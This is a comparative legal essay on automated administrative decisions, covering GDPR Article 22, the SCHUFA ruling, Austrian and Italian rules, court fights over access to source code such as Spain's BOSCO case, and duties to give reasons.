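- The system must be sufficiently traceable in technical terms, which for a learned model includes its training data.
- A competent authority must test the system before use and document the tests.
- Officials must be able to stop a case and take it over for as long as this is technically possible.
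- Officials must carry out continuing checks, which the notes describe as spot checks.

According to the notes, a strict reading of "traceable" would make learned models practically unusable, so there need only be enough information to make a well-founded forecast of the results. Under the notes, a system should also not, as a rule, develop its own way of producing results. Every adaptation to new law or case law needs new approval and another test phase.

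Anyone who receives an automated decision may object within two weeks without giving a reason. The objection cancels the decision, and a human official has to make a new one. The authority may also revoke or change an automated decision on its own initiative within two months, a power that Süleyman Zorba of the Greens criticised as a threat to legal certainty (APA-OTS). Automated penalty notices follow their existing appeal routes instead.

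According to the notes, a decision counts as human only if an official has comprehensively checked the software's draft and then confirmed it. If an official clicks "approve" without reading the draft, the decision would therefore seem to count as automated and need an ordinance.

Austria's business chamber, WKÖ (2026), expects the reform to speed up simple, standardised mass procedures. The digital rights group epicenter.works (2026) insists that final responsibility must stay with a human, but it partly agrees with WKÖ. In an open letter, it accepts automation for clearly defined, low-risk, rule-based mass cases and objects mainly to language models. Nobody knows how much money automated decisions will save. The government's impact assessment, the Austrian Parliament's *Vorblatt*, gives a figure for a minor change to penalty notices but none for automated decisions, because authorities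 are free not to use them.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR bars significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

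Only one of the exceptions needs to apply, because the text, as quoted by Parona, the study's expert on the EU, joins them with "or". EU law therefore permits a member state to authorise fully automated decisions if it adds safeguards, as Germany, France and now Austria have done. The Austrian government relies on this exception and offers the two-week objection as its main safeguard. Conticelli, however, describes the parallel rule for the EU's own institutions as if it required both authorisation by law and individual consent, and she calls full automation problematic in almost all EU jurisdictions.

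In some fields, EU law does require human involvement. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which concerned the automated analysis of communications data for security purposes, the Court of Justice required someone to re-examine each result by non-automated means before the authorities took any measure against a person. Parona applies this requirement to automated decisions more generally, although the surveillance in that case was far more intrusive than a check on restaurant turnover.

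In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal, which needed the approval of the European Parliament and the Council, would replace the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a list of cases in which they are allowed. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. This clarification would help banks and online shops much more than public authorities, which would still need an authorising law.

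### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

Because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a public body might try to avoid it by having an official sign off on the system's output. EU data protection authorities warned in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the official must have the authority and competence to change the result.

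On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the rule. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her the score and an outline of the method, but it withheld the weighting as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

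The judges wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's action had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the person affected does not have to invoke it.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court soon applied the SCHUFA ruling to a public body. The employment service had planned to sort job seekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work, and its counsellors would have been free to change the result. In December 2023 the court set aside a judgment in the service's favour, holding that the calculation could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what the counsellors did.

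The same argument could apply to the suggestions that Germany's migration bill envisages for asylum cases, which section 35a does not cover because an official signs the decision. But the Court of Justice set no numerical threshold for when a decision draws "strongly" on a score. To prove that it does, an applicant needs to know how often officials depart from the system's suggestions, and usually only the authority has that information.

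### Italy: non-exclusivity and Law 132

In its December 2019 judgment on the teachers' postings, the Italian Council of State derived a principle of non-exclusivity from Article 22. Under this principle, the decision process must include a human who can check, validate or refute the automated result. D'Ancona, writing on Italy in the same collection as Zußner and Wang, lists the same exceptions as Article 22. He thinks the bonus platform violates the principle because it does not let Mrs Ratatouille resubmit her application.

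The principle does not specify how closely an official must examine a decision. An official who could overturn any of 10,000 postings might satisfy it without reading any of the files. The first person to assess the facts may then be a judge. A Naples tribunal recognised this in 2022 when it said that a court might have to make assessments "on a 'human' level" for the first time.

Law 132 of 2025 limits AI to supporting the official who decides. It is stricter than Article 22 because it has no equivalent exceptions. But it uses the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act, which does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. A rule-based program that assigns teachers to schools can therefore still issue decisions under the Council of State's principle, while a learned model may only be used to advise the official. This distinction is sensible, although it makes an official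 personally responsible for advice that may be very hard to check.

### The reserve of humanity

Some Spanish and Italian scholars want to go further and reserve certain decisions for people, however capable the software is. Their term, *reserva de humanidad* in Spanish and *riserva di umanità* in Italian, echoes the reservation of statute. Juli Ponce Solé proposed the idea in Spain in 2019 and recommended a ban on using AI to exercise discretion. Gallone's *Riserva di umanità e funzioni amministrative* (2023) looks for a basis for the idea in Italian law. Spain's Charter of Digital Rights of 2021, which is not binding, would leave discretionary decisions to people unless a legal rule allows automation with adequate safeguards.

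Supporters of reserving discretionary decisions for humans argue that discretion exists for cases the legislature did not foresee. An official can recognize an unusual case, whereas a model trained on past decisions tends to repeat their pattern. Ponce Solé also values empathy, which an official can feel for an applicant and a program cannot. An official can be questioned, disciplined and held responsible.

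Cerrillo-i-Martínez, the Spanish expert in the 2026 study, prefers a precautionary test to a fixed boundary. The test would depend on the type of decision, the quality of the data, the state of the technology and whether the authority can explain the result. He notes that some algorithms can already make complex judgments. Another objection, in the Austrian notes, is that authorities often bind their discretion in advance through internal guidelines, which a program could apply as an official does. Human officials also have prejudices and bad days.

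A permanent ban on automated decisions should not depend on what software cannot do, because software improves. The argument that a human must be responsible for each decision does not weaken in this way, but it supports a right to have a named person reconsider the case at least as well as it supports a ban. The case for reserving decisions for human officials is strongest where the outcome depends on a person's unusual circumstances, such as whether to remove a child from a family, and weak for a benefit with a fixed turnover threshold.

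### Britain and America: a human afterwards

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article's general prohibition with a permission. An organisation may now take significant decisions entirely by software if it informs the person affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. The act treats a decision as fully automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may specify by regulation what this means. Unlike a German authority, a British one does not need a special provision to authorise the automation.

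US federal law contains no general right to a human decision. Due process guarantees notice and some opportunity for a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court required an agency to let welfare recipients appear in person before an impartial decision-maker before it cut off their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court weighed the person's interest and the risk of error against the burden on the government, and allowed an agency to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later. Under this approach, software could make the initial decision and a human could hear the appeal.

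In an April 2025 memorandum, the president's budget office similarly told agencies that use "high-impact" AI to ensure human oversight and to offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

### Mrs Ratatouille asks for a person

The table applies these rules to the bonus refusal, assuming that Mrs Ratatouille runs the restaurant in her own name. It draws on the national experts' answers in the 2026 study and adds the Austrian and British reforms.

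| Legal system | May software refuse the bonus alone? | How can she reach a human? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, if a legal provision permits it and the office has no discretion | Formal objection where available, then a court |
| France | Yes, if the authority discloses the algorithm and can explain it | Appeal to the administration, which may not rely on the algorithm alone |
| Italy | Only under an Article 22 exception, and not if the platform counts as AI | An official must be able to overturn the result |
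| Spain | Yes, if the rules fix every requirement | Ordinary administrative appeal |
| Austria (new law) | Yes, if an ordinance lists the bonus | Objection within two weeks, without reasons |
| United Kingdom | Yes, with safeguards | Request for human intervention, then judicial review |
| United States | Probably | Possibly an appeal or hearing, depending on the program |

The Austrian objection is the easiest to use. Any party can raise it, including a company that owned the restaurant, which the GDPR would not protect. If no ordinance lists the bonus, the automated refusal has no legal effect. If the authority merely skipped the test phase, the refusal is unlawful but stands unless the applicant objects in time.

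She might also want to speak to someone before the refusal. Most German scholars would grant her a hearing then, but the courts do not, because they think a refused applicant has not yet acquired a right that the authority could take away. She has a similar problem with *Goldberg* in the United States, where she may also be unable to sue. A federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed the claim of a man who had lost a pandemic payment through a computer error, ruling that he had not shown an injury that would let him sue. The American experts Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman suggest that the ruling may apply only to tax cases.

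Human review would help the applicant if she had typed a wrong figure or the platform had misread one, because an official could ask for her accounts. If her turnover had fallen by slightly less than the threshold, the official would have to refuse her, as the platform did.

### Do human reviewers correct the software?

All these safeguards assume that an official who looks at a wrong result will notice the mistake. Officials may miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong.

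From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the result but did so in about 0.6% of cases, according to figures published in 2015 by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. A low rate might mean that the program was nearly always right or that staff tended to defer to it, so researchers have used experiments to separate the two explanations.

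*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched ethnic stereotypes, but this pattern did not recur among the civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the difference to the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination.

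In a larger experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The results were less encouraging, as participants followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair. The participants were bankers and recruiters rather than officials, but the task resembles choosing among applicants for a grant.

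Reviewers did better at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. Staff had spoken to the caller and could consult other records, so they had other information to compare with the score.

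Information that is independent of the software probably matters more than an official's signature. An Italian official who sees only a model's recommendation can take responsibility for it without being able to judge it. An Austrian official who receives an objection without reasons may have only the data that the software used, unless the objector adds something or the official investigates. Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. Green wants agencies to show that the oversight works before they rely on it.

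Authorities could start by recording how often their staff depart from a system's output. If Polish job centres still used the profiling program, an override rate of 0.6% would be strong evidence under SCHUFA that the program, not the counsellor, was making the decision.

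## Is the program a public rule or a trade secret?

An official can correct a program, and a court can review it, only if someone outside the team that built it can find out what it does. Authorities that keep their software secret usually argue that code is not an official document, that it belongs to them or to a supplier, or that hackers would exploit it if it were published. Courts in Italy and Spain have rejected these arguments, and France has settled most of the question by statute. American courts have tended to let programs stay secret and ask whether an agency may rely on them.

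### Italy: teachers sent to distant schools

After a 2015 school reform, Italy's education ministry hired tens of thousands of teachers on permanent contracts and used software to assign them to posts across the country. Some were sent to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the schools they had asked for. The ministry also used software for transfers in 2016, and a teachers' union asked for the source code for that software. According to della Cananea, the ministry replied that the code was not an administrative document and that intellectual property law protected it.

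On 22 March 2017 the regional administrative tribunal in Rome ordered the ministry to hand over a copy of the program. It reasoned that if software alone determines where a teacher goes, the software is itself an administrative act in electronic form, so the ordinary right of access to documents covers it. Copyright would stop the union from exploiting the program commercially, but not from reading it. The ministry had supplied a description of the program in Italian, but a description cannot show whether the program works as described, and the tribunal did not accept it as a substitute.

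The Council of State ruled on the placements themselves in judgment 2270 of April 2019. It treated the algorithm as a general administrative rule that people had written in mathematical form. The algorithm therefore had to respect the principles that govern any such rule, including publicity, reasonableness and proportionality, and judges could review it in full. The Council held that the ministry's inability to explain how the software had distributed the posts was enough to make the procedure unlawful.

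The judgment also defined knowability. People must be able to find out who designed the algorithm, how they developed it, how it reaches a decision, which priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. The authority must also explain the formula in terms of the underlying legal rule, in a way that citizens and judges can understand. A good explanation might be enough without the source code, which would not meet this requirement on its own.

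In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the Council linked knowability to the GDPR's right to information about the logic of automated decisions. It also recognised non-exclusivity, the rule that a human must be able to overturn the result, and a duty to prevent discriminatory effects. In a passage that della Cananea quotes, the judges explained that choosing, ordering and interpreting data involves "choices and assumptions that are far from neutral". They held that a private company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. The Council confirmed these principles in another teachers' case, judgment 881 of February 2020.

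### Houston: a score that nobody could check

The Houston school district in Texas judged its teachers partly by EVAAS, a score that a private company, SAS, calculated. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average. The district converted the result into a rating, from well below average to well above it, and aimed to remove 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

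SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets. The district did not have them either, so it could not check scores and did not try. It told teachers that it could not correct one score because doing so would change other teachers' scores. The teachers' union and several teachers sued in federal court.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (May 2017), Judge Stephen Smith dismissed most of the teachers' claims but let the procedural due process claim go to trial. Under the US Constitution, a public employer must give a teacher with a protected job a real chance to contest the reasons for dismissal. The judge noted that a score could be wrong because of a mistyped figure or a fault in the code, and that a teacher who could not repeat the calculation would never know. He did not order SAS, which calculated the scores, to disclose anything. He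 wrote that if an agency bases such decisions on a secret algorithm incompatible with due process, the remedy is to strike down the policy and leave the trade secret alone.

The parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. Houston's teachers never learned how SAS had calculated their scores. This remedy works well for someone who wants to keep a job, but is less useful to someone who suspects that a program misapplies the law and wants to find the mistake.

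### The same dispute in other countries

One hypothetical case in the 2026 study closely follows the Italian litigation. Caio, a teacher near the top of the ranking, is assigned to a school far from home that he never asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues get their first choice. When the authority refuses to show him the source code, he goes to court to get it, and also objects there that the authority did not publish the criteria and that no human checked the result.

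Della Cananea finds that most of the systems would give Caio access, but by different routes. In Estonia, anyone can already look up the code of such public systems online. In Italy, he could obtain a court order fairly easily. He could also expect to succeed in Spain, where the guidelines of the independent bodies responsible for access to documents would be important. French legislation lists what the authority must disclose, including the parameters and, where possible, their weight. In the United States, it is at least debatable whether a court would order access, because of intellectual property and the federal courts' restrictive approach. The Chinese expert also sees intellectual property as a possible obstacle, which the court would have to weigh against the interest in transparency.

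Access to the code would not necessarily get Caio the post. A German court would expect him to show that the colleague who got it was less suitable. Even if he succeeded, the court would normally order the authority to decide again without the faulty algorithm. Section 46 of the German act and a similar Italian rule protect decisions from being overturned for harmless formal defects, but the German experts doubt that an authority could dismiss this error as irrelevant. Caio might win without seeing the code on the British expert's argument that the outcome itself, a ranking that favours weaker candidates, appears to breach equal treatment.

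### BOSCO: seven years for a source code

Vulnerable households in Spain can get a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. A royal decree of 2017 sets the conditions, such as income limits and family circumstances. People apply to an electricity supplier, whose staff enter their details into BOSCO, an online program provided by the ministry for the ecological transition. BOSCO checks the details against official databases and displays one of three results: the applicant meets the requirements, the applicant does not meet them, or the check could not be completed. The supplier must follow the result. A refusal on the merits comes without reasons, and an applicant who disagrees can complain to the consumer services.

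In 2018 Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors Spanish public institutions, asked the ministry for BOSCO's source code, technical specification, test results and any other document that showed how the program worked. Civio said that BOSCO was wrongly refusing widows and demanding from large families a consent that the rules did not require. The Tribunal Supremo, Spain's supreme court, recounts the dispute in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the judgment that ended it.

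The ministry did not reply, which Spanish law treats as a refusal. In February 2019 the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, the public body that hears such complaints, ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which the Council considered intellectual property. Civio received a functional analysis, which describes what the program does, and a set of test cases with the expected result for each type of applicant.

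Civio sued for BOSCO's code and lost twice, in December 2021 and April 2024. The judges held that BOSCO was only a tool within a procedure. In their view, anyone wrongly refused could still go to court, which would check the refusal against the decree rather than the program. They also accepted that disclosing the code would be dangerous. A ministry official had testified that attackers could study it for undiscovered weaknesses and reach data on applicants' taxes, disabilities or experience of domestic violence. The official also warned that attackers could use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

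### How the Spanish judges weighed the interests

Under Spain's transparency act, anyone can access public information without explaining why they want it. An authority may refuse on grounds such as intellectual property and public security, but it must apply these grounds proportionately and weigh them against the interest in disclosure in each case. The Tribunal Supremo found that the lower courts had not weighed these interests at all.

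The government won the first part of the argument over intellectual property. Spanish copyright law does not protect laws, regulations or administrative acts. Civio had argued that this exclusion covered BOSCO because the program translates a decree into code and applies it to each applicant. The judges disagreed and classified BOSCO as a computer program, so copyright protects its code.

They then asked how much weight this protection deserved. Copyright allows creators to recover their costs and rewards them for their work. These reasons mattered little here, because the ministry had written BOSCO to meet a requirement of electricity law, for public purposes and outside any market. The public, however, had an interest in knowing whether the program follows the decree that sets out who gets help against energy poverty. If the ministry feared unauthorised copying, it could make Civio sign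 a confidentiality undertaking or forbid it to use the code for other purposes.

On security, the judges could not reopen the lower courts' findings of fact, so they accepted that disclosure makes a program's weaknesses more serious. But the National Cryptologic Centre, the state's own expert body, had said that this was true of any program. If a risk common to all software justified secrecy, no authority would ever have to release code, and parliament had not created an absolute exception. The judges added that outside readers also find weaknesses that the authority can then fix. Spain had itself published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. BOSCO's code contained no applicants' data, and the government had not described the risk precisely enough.

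The judges also explained that the functional analysis was not enough because only the code would allow an exact comparison between the program's instructions and the legal conditions. They stressed that BOSCO gives no reasons for its refusals, that an error in a program recurs in every similar case, and that Spain had no independent authority to check such software. On 11 September 2025 they ordered the ministry to give Civio the code.

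### Did Civio need the code?

Several Spanish administrative lawyers think the judges misunderstood how BOSCO's mistakes can be found. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, argues that nobody needs the code to find them. The decree fixes every condition and leaves no discretion, so a widow who shows that she meets the conditions has proved that her refusal was a mistake. An official who compared the refusals with the applications would quickly have seen the problem. He thinks the real defects were that BOSCO gave no reasons and that no human checked its refusals, and that access to the code cannot make up for either. He still welcomes the judgment, because access to the code may be essential for systems that learn from data.

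He is right about the individual widow. The mistakes Civio reported were also found without the code, which supports his point. But Civio wanted to know whether there were others, and comparing refusals with the decree reveals only the mistakes in cases someone has examined. Many refused applicants will assume the program is right. Someone who reads the code can find a wrong condition before anyone complains, including one that affects a rare type of household. The ministry could have achieved much the same by running a large set of invented households through BOSCO and publishing the results, an option the judges did not consider.

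The order to release the code set no deadline, although Spanish procedural law allows a winning party to ask for enforcement after two months. It imposed none of the confidentiality conditions that the judges had suggested. It did not require the ministry to repair BOSCO, because the case concerned only access to the code. In November 2024, the Spanish data protection agency had already classified BOSCO's results as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. According to Tahirí Moreno, the agency penalised the ministry for failing to guarantee human intervention, assess the program's impact on data protection and inform applicants. He wrote in autumn 2025 that officials were still not checking refusals.

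Scholars also disagree about how widely the judgment applies. Alejandro Huergo Lora, one of its main critics, thinks it depends on two favourable facts: the applicant was a respected watchdog, and the state owned the software. Juli Ponce Solé sees it as a leading case. The text supports parts of both readings. The judges mentioned Civio's role as a watchdog and relied heavily on public ownership, so a company's program would be a harder case. But the transparency act gives the same right to everyone, and the judges based their general statements on the Spanish constitution. They did not create an automatic right to see code, because they held only that transparency "may require" access on occasion.

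The transparency council had changed its position before the judgment and granted access to other algorithms, including the one that calculates contributory pensions. On 10 September 2025 the court agreed to hear the council's appeal over software that the Madrid region uses in the draws for civil service selection panels.

### France: the code is a document, with exceptions

France reached the same point earlier. In January 2015 the commission that advises on access to documents decided that the source code of the state's income tax calculator was an administrative document. The administrative court in Paris confirmed this in March 2016, and the tax administration published the code soon afterwards. In October 2016 parliament added source code to the statutory list of administrative documents, so an organisation like Civio would not have to argue in France that code is one.

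A French authority may still withhold code if releasing it would endanger public security or the security of its information systems, or reveal business secrets. Copyright matters more when a private supplier wrote the code. In 2017 the Conseil d'État held that an authority must obtain a third-party author's consent before it releases an unpublished work. An Italian authority, by contrast, cannot rely on its supplier's wish for confidentiality.

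Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions, shows how parliament can create a further exception. The education ministry published the code of the platform, which passes applications and offers between applicants and universities. But each university ranks its own applicants, and many use their own formula to weight school marks and other information. The student union UNEF asked the University of the Antilles for its formula and code. In February 2019 the administrative court in Guadeloupe ordered the university to disclose them.

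The Conseil d'État overturned that ruling on 12 June 2019. The law on university admissions has a special rule protecting the secrecy of the teachers' deliberations. Applicants who ask may learn the criteria and the educational reasons behind the decision in their own case. The judges read this rule as denying access to everyone else, including student unions.

The union then challenged the rule before the Conseil constitutionnel. On 3 April 2020 the Conseil recognised for the first time a constitutional right of access to administrative documents. It based the right on Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, under which society may ask every public official to account for their administration. The Conseil accepted that parliament could protect the teachers' deliberations, but upheld the rule only on condition that, at the end of each admissions round, every institution publishes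 its criteria and states how far it used algorithms to examine applications.

The compromise gives the public criteria but no code. Once the round is over, a school-leaver can see that a university's criteria counted mathematics twice, but nobody outside can check whether the spreadsheet did. The Parcoursup case also had the opposite result from the BOSCO case. The Spanish judges gave extra weight to Civio's request because it was a watchdog, relying on a 2016 ruling of the European Court of Human Rights about access to information for such groups. In France, the student union lost because it was not an applicant.

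### Is an algorithm a regulation?

If a program is a regulation, the authority must adopt it by the procedure for regulations and publish it in full. Copyright then does not prevent publication, and a court can strike down a wrong condition for everyone. Boix Palop (2026), in *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos*, defends treating programs as regulations, a view he first put forward in 2020. Following Hans Kelsen, he holds that a text is a norm if it prescribes or authorises conduct, whatever its grammatical form. He argues that a program meets this test if it settles in advance how an authority will treat every case of a certain kind, so the guarantees for regulations should apply to it, adapted to the technology.

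He also points to an inconsistency in Spanish law. The law on delivery riders requires platform companies to tell their workers how the algorithms that allocate orders work, while Law 40/2015 only requires an authority to name the bodies responsible for a system. The 1992 predecessor of Law 40/2015 could even be read as requiring authorities to approve and publicise the programs they used.

Boix Palop acknowledges that most Spanish scholars reject his thesis. In the best-known reply, Huergo Lora compares BOSCO to a calculator, or to the program the tax agency uses to work out what people owe. He argues that no decision is left to such a tool because everything is already settled in the decree. On this view, asking for its code is as pointless as asking to look inside an official's mind. Other critics would apply the rules on administrative acts, which protect individuals by requiring reasons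 and allowing appeals.

The Spanish judges also declined to treat BOSCO as a regulation, and Tahirí Moreno thinks this ends the debate. Boix Palop and Ponce Solé see it as a missed opportunity. Boix Palop hopes that parliament will settle the matter, and he is somewhat encouraged by a passage in which the judges said that the reasons for an automated decision lie in the parameters that define the code.

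The calculator comparison works as long as the program does what the decree says. According to Civio, BOSCO required a consent that the decree did not mention. Huergo Lora would call this a mistake that each family can have corrected, while for Boix Palop it is an unlawful rule that the authority has to remove for everyone. Boix Palop's description fits the practical problem better because the same mistake affects every family that applies. But even without treating all software as regulation, the law could let courts order an authority to correct a program that departs from the law.

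His argument is stronger when a program adds something that the published rules do not contain. The Arkansas Department of Human Services paid for carers to help disabled people at home. Until 2016, nurses assessed how many hours each person needed. The department then introduced a formula that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Some people lost many hours of care although their condition had not improved. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

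Arkansas law requires an agency to announce a new rule and give the public a chance to comment. Ledgerwood and others argued that the department had never properly announced the formula. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against its use, and in May 2018 a county judge declared the rule invalid because the notice was defective. The litigation also exposed mistakes in how the software handled people with diabetes and cerebral palsy.

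The Arkansas courts treated the formula as a rule, as Boix Palop wants Spanish courts to do, and they needed no new theory. The formula was plainly a rule because it replaced a nurse's judgment with fixed allocations, whereas BOSCO was supposed to add nothing to the decree. The Italian Council of State came closer to the Arkansas position when it called the teachers' algorithm a general administrative rule, but it based its conclusions on transparency and did not require the ministry to repeat the procedure for making regulations. That procedure gives the public a chance to object but does not guarantee a better formula, because an agency that loses on notice can announce the same formula correctly and adopt it again.

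### What code reveals about a learned model

Most of the disputes above concern rule-based programs, in which a reader can look for a wrong condition. Idaho's Medicaid budget software is a simple example of a program that is not rule-based. In 2011 the state cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities, some by as much as 30%. When they asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, officials called the method a trade secret.

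*K.W. v. Armstrong* forced Idaho to disclose the tool it used to set Medicaid participants' budgets, a spreadsheet formula that officials had derived statistically from past spending. Disclosing the weights did not show whether they were right. The main problem was that the state had discarded about two thirds of the underlying records because of gaps and errors, then fitted the formula to the rest. In March 2016 a federal judge held that the tool produced arbitrary results and breached due process. He also found that participants lacked the information they needed to contest their budgets.

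In Houston, the claim rested mainly on the secrecy of the calculation, because nobody could test the scores. In Idaho, the court could examine the method and found it unreliable. To show this, the plaintiffs needed the formula, the data behind it and a statistician to explain them.

With larger models, the weights also become unreadable. Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the BOSCO judgment, makes this point about deep learning in *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública*. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. Its results can be very accurate, but it is hard to see how any one piece of data affected a prediction.

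The source code of a neural network is often short. It describes the network's structure and the steps of the calculation. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which can number in the billions, so two agencies could use identical code and get opposite results because they trained it on different records.

The code can still be worth having, because people write the parts that surround the model, and these parts often matter legally. If a tax office scores returns with a learned model, for example, the code will show whether the model receives the taxpayer's postcode or nationality, what happens when a field is empty, and the score above which the office opens an audit. If it uses a language model, the office's written instructions to the model may be the most revealing part, since they resemble the internal guidelines that officials follow. None of this would explain why a particular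 return received a high score.

Boix Palop therefore asks for more than code for models that learn from data. He wants authorities to disclose the training data and all available technical parameters, so that outsiders can at least look for errors and bias. He accepts that this will not make a model as intelligible as a regulation. His proposal also raises a privacy problem that the Spanish judges did not face. They could separate BOSCO's code from applicants' data, but training records are often personal data, and researchers have sometimes recovered such data from a model's parameters. Disclosure could also undermine a fraud model, because people who know exactly what triggers an audit can avoid it.

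Letting outsiders run the model may therefore help more than letting them read it. The English Court of Appeal ordered something similar in 2008, in *R (Eisai) v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*. The institute, which advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost, had used a spreadsheet model to assess drugs for Alzheimer's disease. It gave the manufacturer Eisai a version that could be read but not run. The court held that the consultation was unfair because Eisai could not change the assumptions and see how the result changed. It thought confidentiality undertakings could protect the model's owners. A teacher or taxpayer with the same access could change one fact about themselves at a time and see the effect on their score, even if nobody could explain the network behind it.

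## Must a decision made with software come with reasons?

Running a model shows how it behaves, but Mrs Ratatouille wants to know which rule and which facts led the office to refuse her the bonus. The duty to give reasons requires an authority to state both. People need reasons to judge whether a decision is worth contesting, and courts need them to review the decision. The duty also makes officials more careful, because they often notice that a case is weak when they have to write it down.

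### Which decisions need reasons

Italy has the broadest rule. Article 3 of Law 241/1990 requires an authority to state the facts and legal grounds for nearly every administrative measure, as they emerged from its inquiry. Section 39 of the German Administrative Procedure Act requires every written or electronic administrative act to state the main factual and legal grounds that led the authority to its decision. If the authority had discretion, the reasons should also show how it used that discretion.

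France and Spain list the decisions that need reasons. The French list includes sanctions and refusals of a benefit that the law grants to everyone who meets its conditions. Article 35 of Spain's Law 39/2015 includes acts that limit a person's rights or legitimate interests and acts that involve discretion. If the bonus office could choose among eligible restaurants, it would owe Mrs Ratatouille reasons in Spain, because it had discretion, but normally not in France.

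In all four countries, a court can annul a decision because the authority failed to give the reasons it owed. In France, an authority that gave no reasons cannot repair the omission by supplying them during the lawsuit. The message that Mrs Ratatouille is "not eligible" would not be an adequate statement of reasons, because it includes neither the condition nor the figure that led to the refusal. A rule-based platform could easily print that her turnover fell by 22% and the decree requires a fall of 30%, since it has just compared the two numbers.

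In November 2022, the administrative tribunal in Naples held that an authority may not omit or shorten its reasons merely because it used an algorithm in the procedure. D'Ancona's answer for Italy in *Case 5* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) cites the ruling.

### The French notice

French law adds a duty that applies only to algorithms. The notice and the explanation on request, which the Conseil constitutionnel relied on in 2018, date from a 2016 act on digital government and cover every individual decision taken "on the basis of" algorithmic processing. Under the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), the agency must provide the following in an intelligible form, unless this would reveal a secret that the law protects:

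- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- the data it processed and where they came from;
- the parameters and, where there are any, their weights, as applied to the person's own situation;
- the operations it carried out.

The reference to the person's own situation matters most. An agency that uses a housing benefit program, for example, has to show what the program did with the tenant's rent and income, and not just describe how the program works in general. The notice can be short. The template on the government's open data site, data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite*, says that the decision rests on an algorithm, states the purpose and links to the rules.

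The penalty for leaving out the notice depends on how much the software did. Etalab (2020), the state's open data team, told agencies that from 1 July 2020 a fully automated decision without the notice would be void. This rule supports Lanna's prediction that the bonus refusal would be struck down.

Most decisions involve an official, and the law specifies no penalty for omitting the notice of an algorithm's use from these decisions. Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, trace this gap to a parliamentary compromise. The Senate had introduced the notice in 2016 against the government's wishes, reasoning that people cannot ask about an algorithm unless they know it exists. In 2018 its law committee proposed adding a penalty to the same article. The government accepted the penalty but put it in the data protection act,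 in an article that covers only fully automated decisions.

Ducros and colleagues then collected 163 rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 that cited the notice article. All but two concerned social benefits, mostly demands for repayment. The claimants suspected that they had been selected for a check because of a risk score. Only one court, in Cergy-Pontoise in December 2022, annulled a decision because the notice was missing. In 37 rulings, the courts remarked that the notice is not a condition of legality. The usual argument was that an official had examined the file after the algorithm selected it, so the demand rested on the official's findings.

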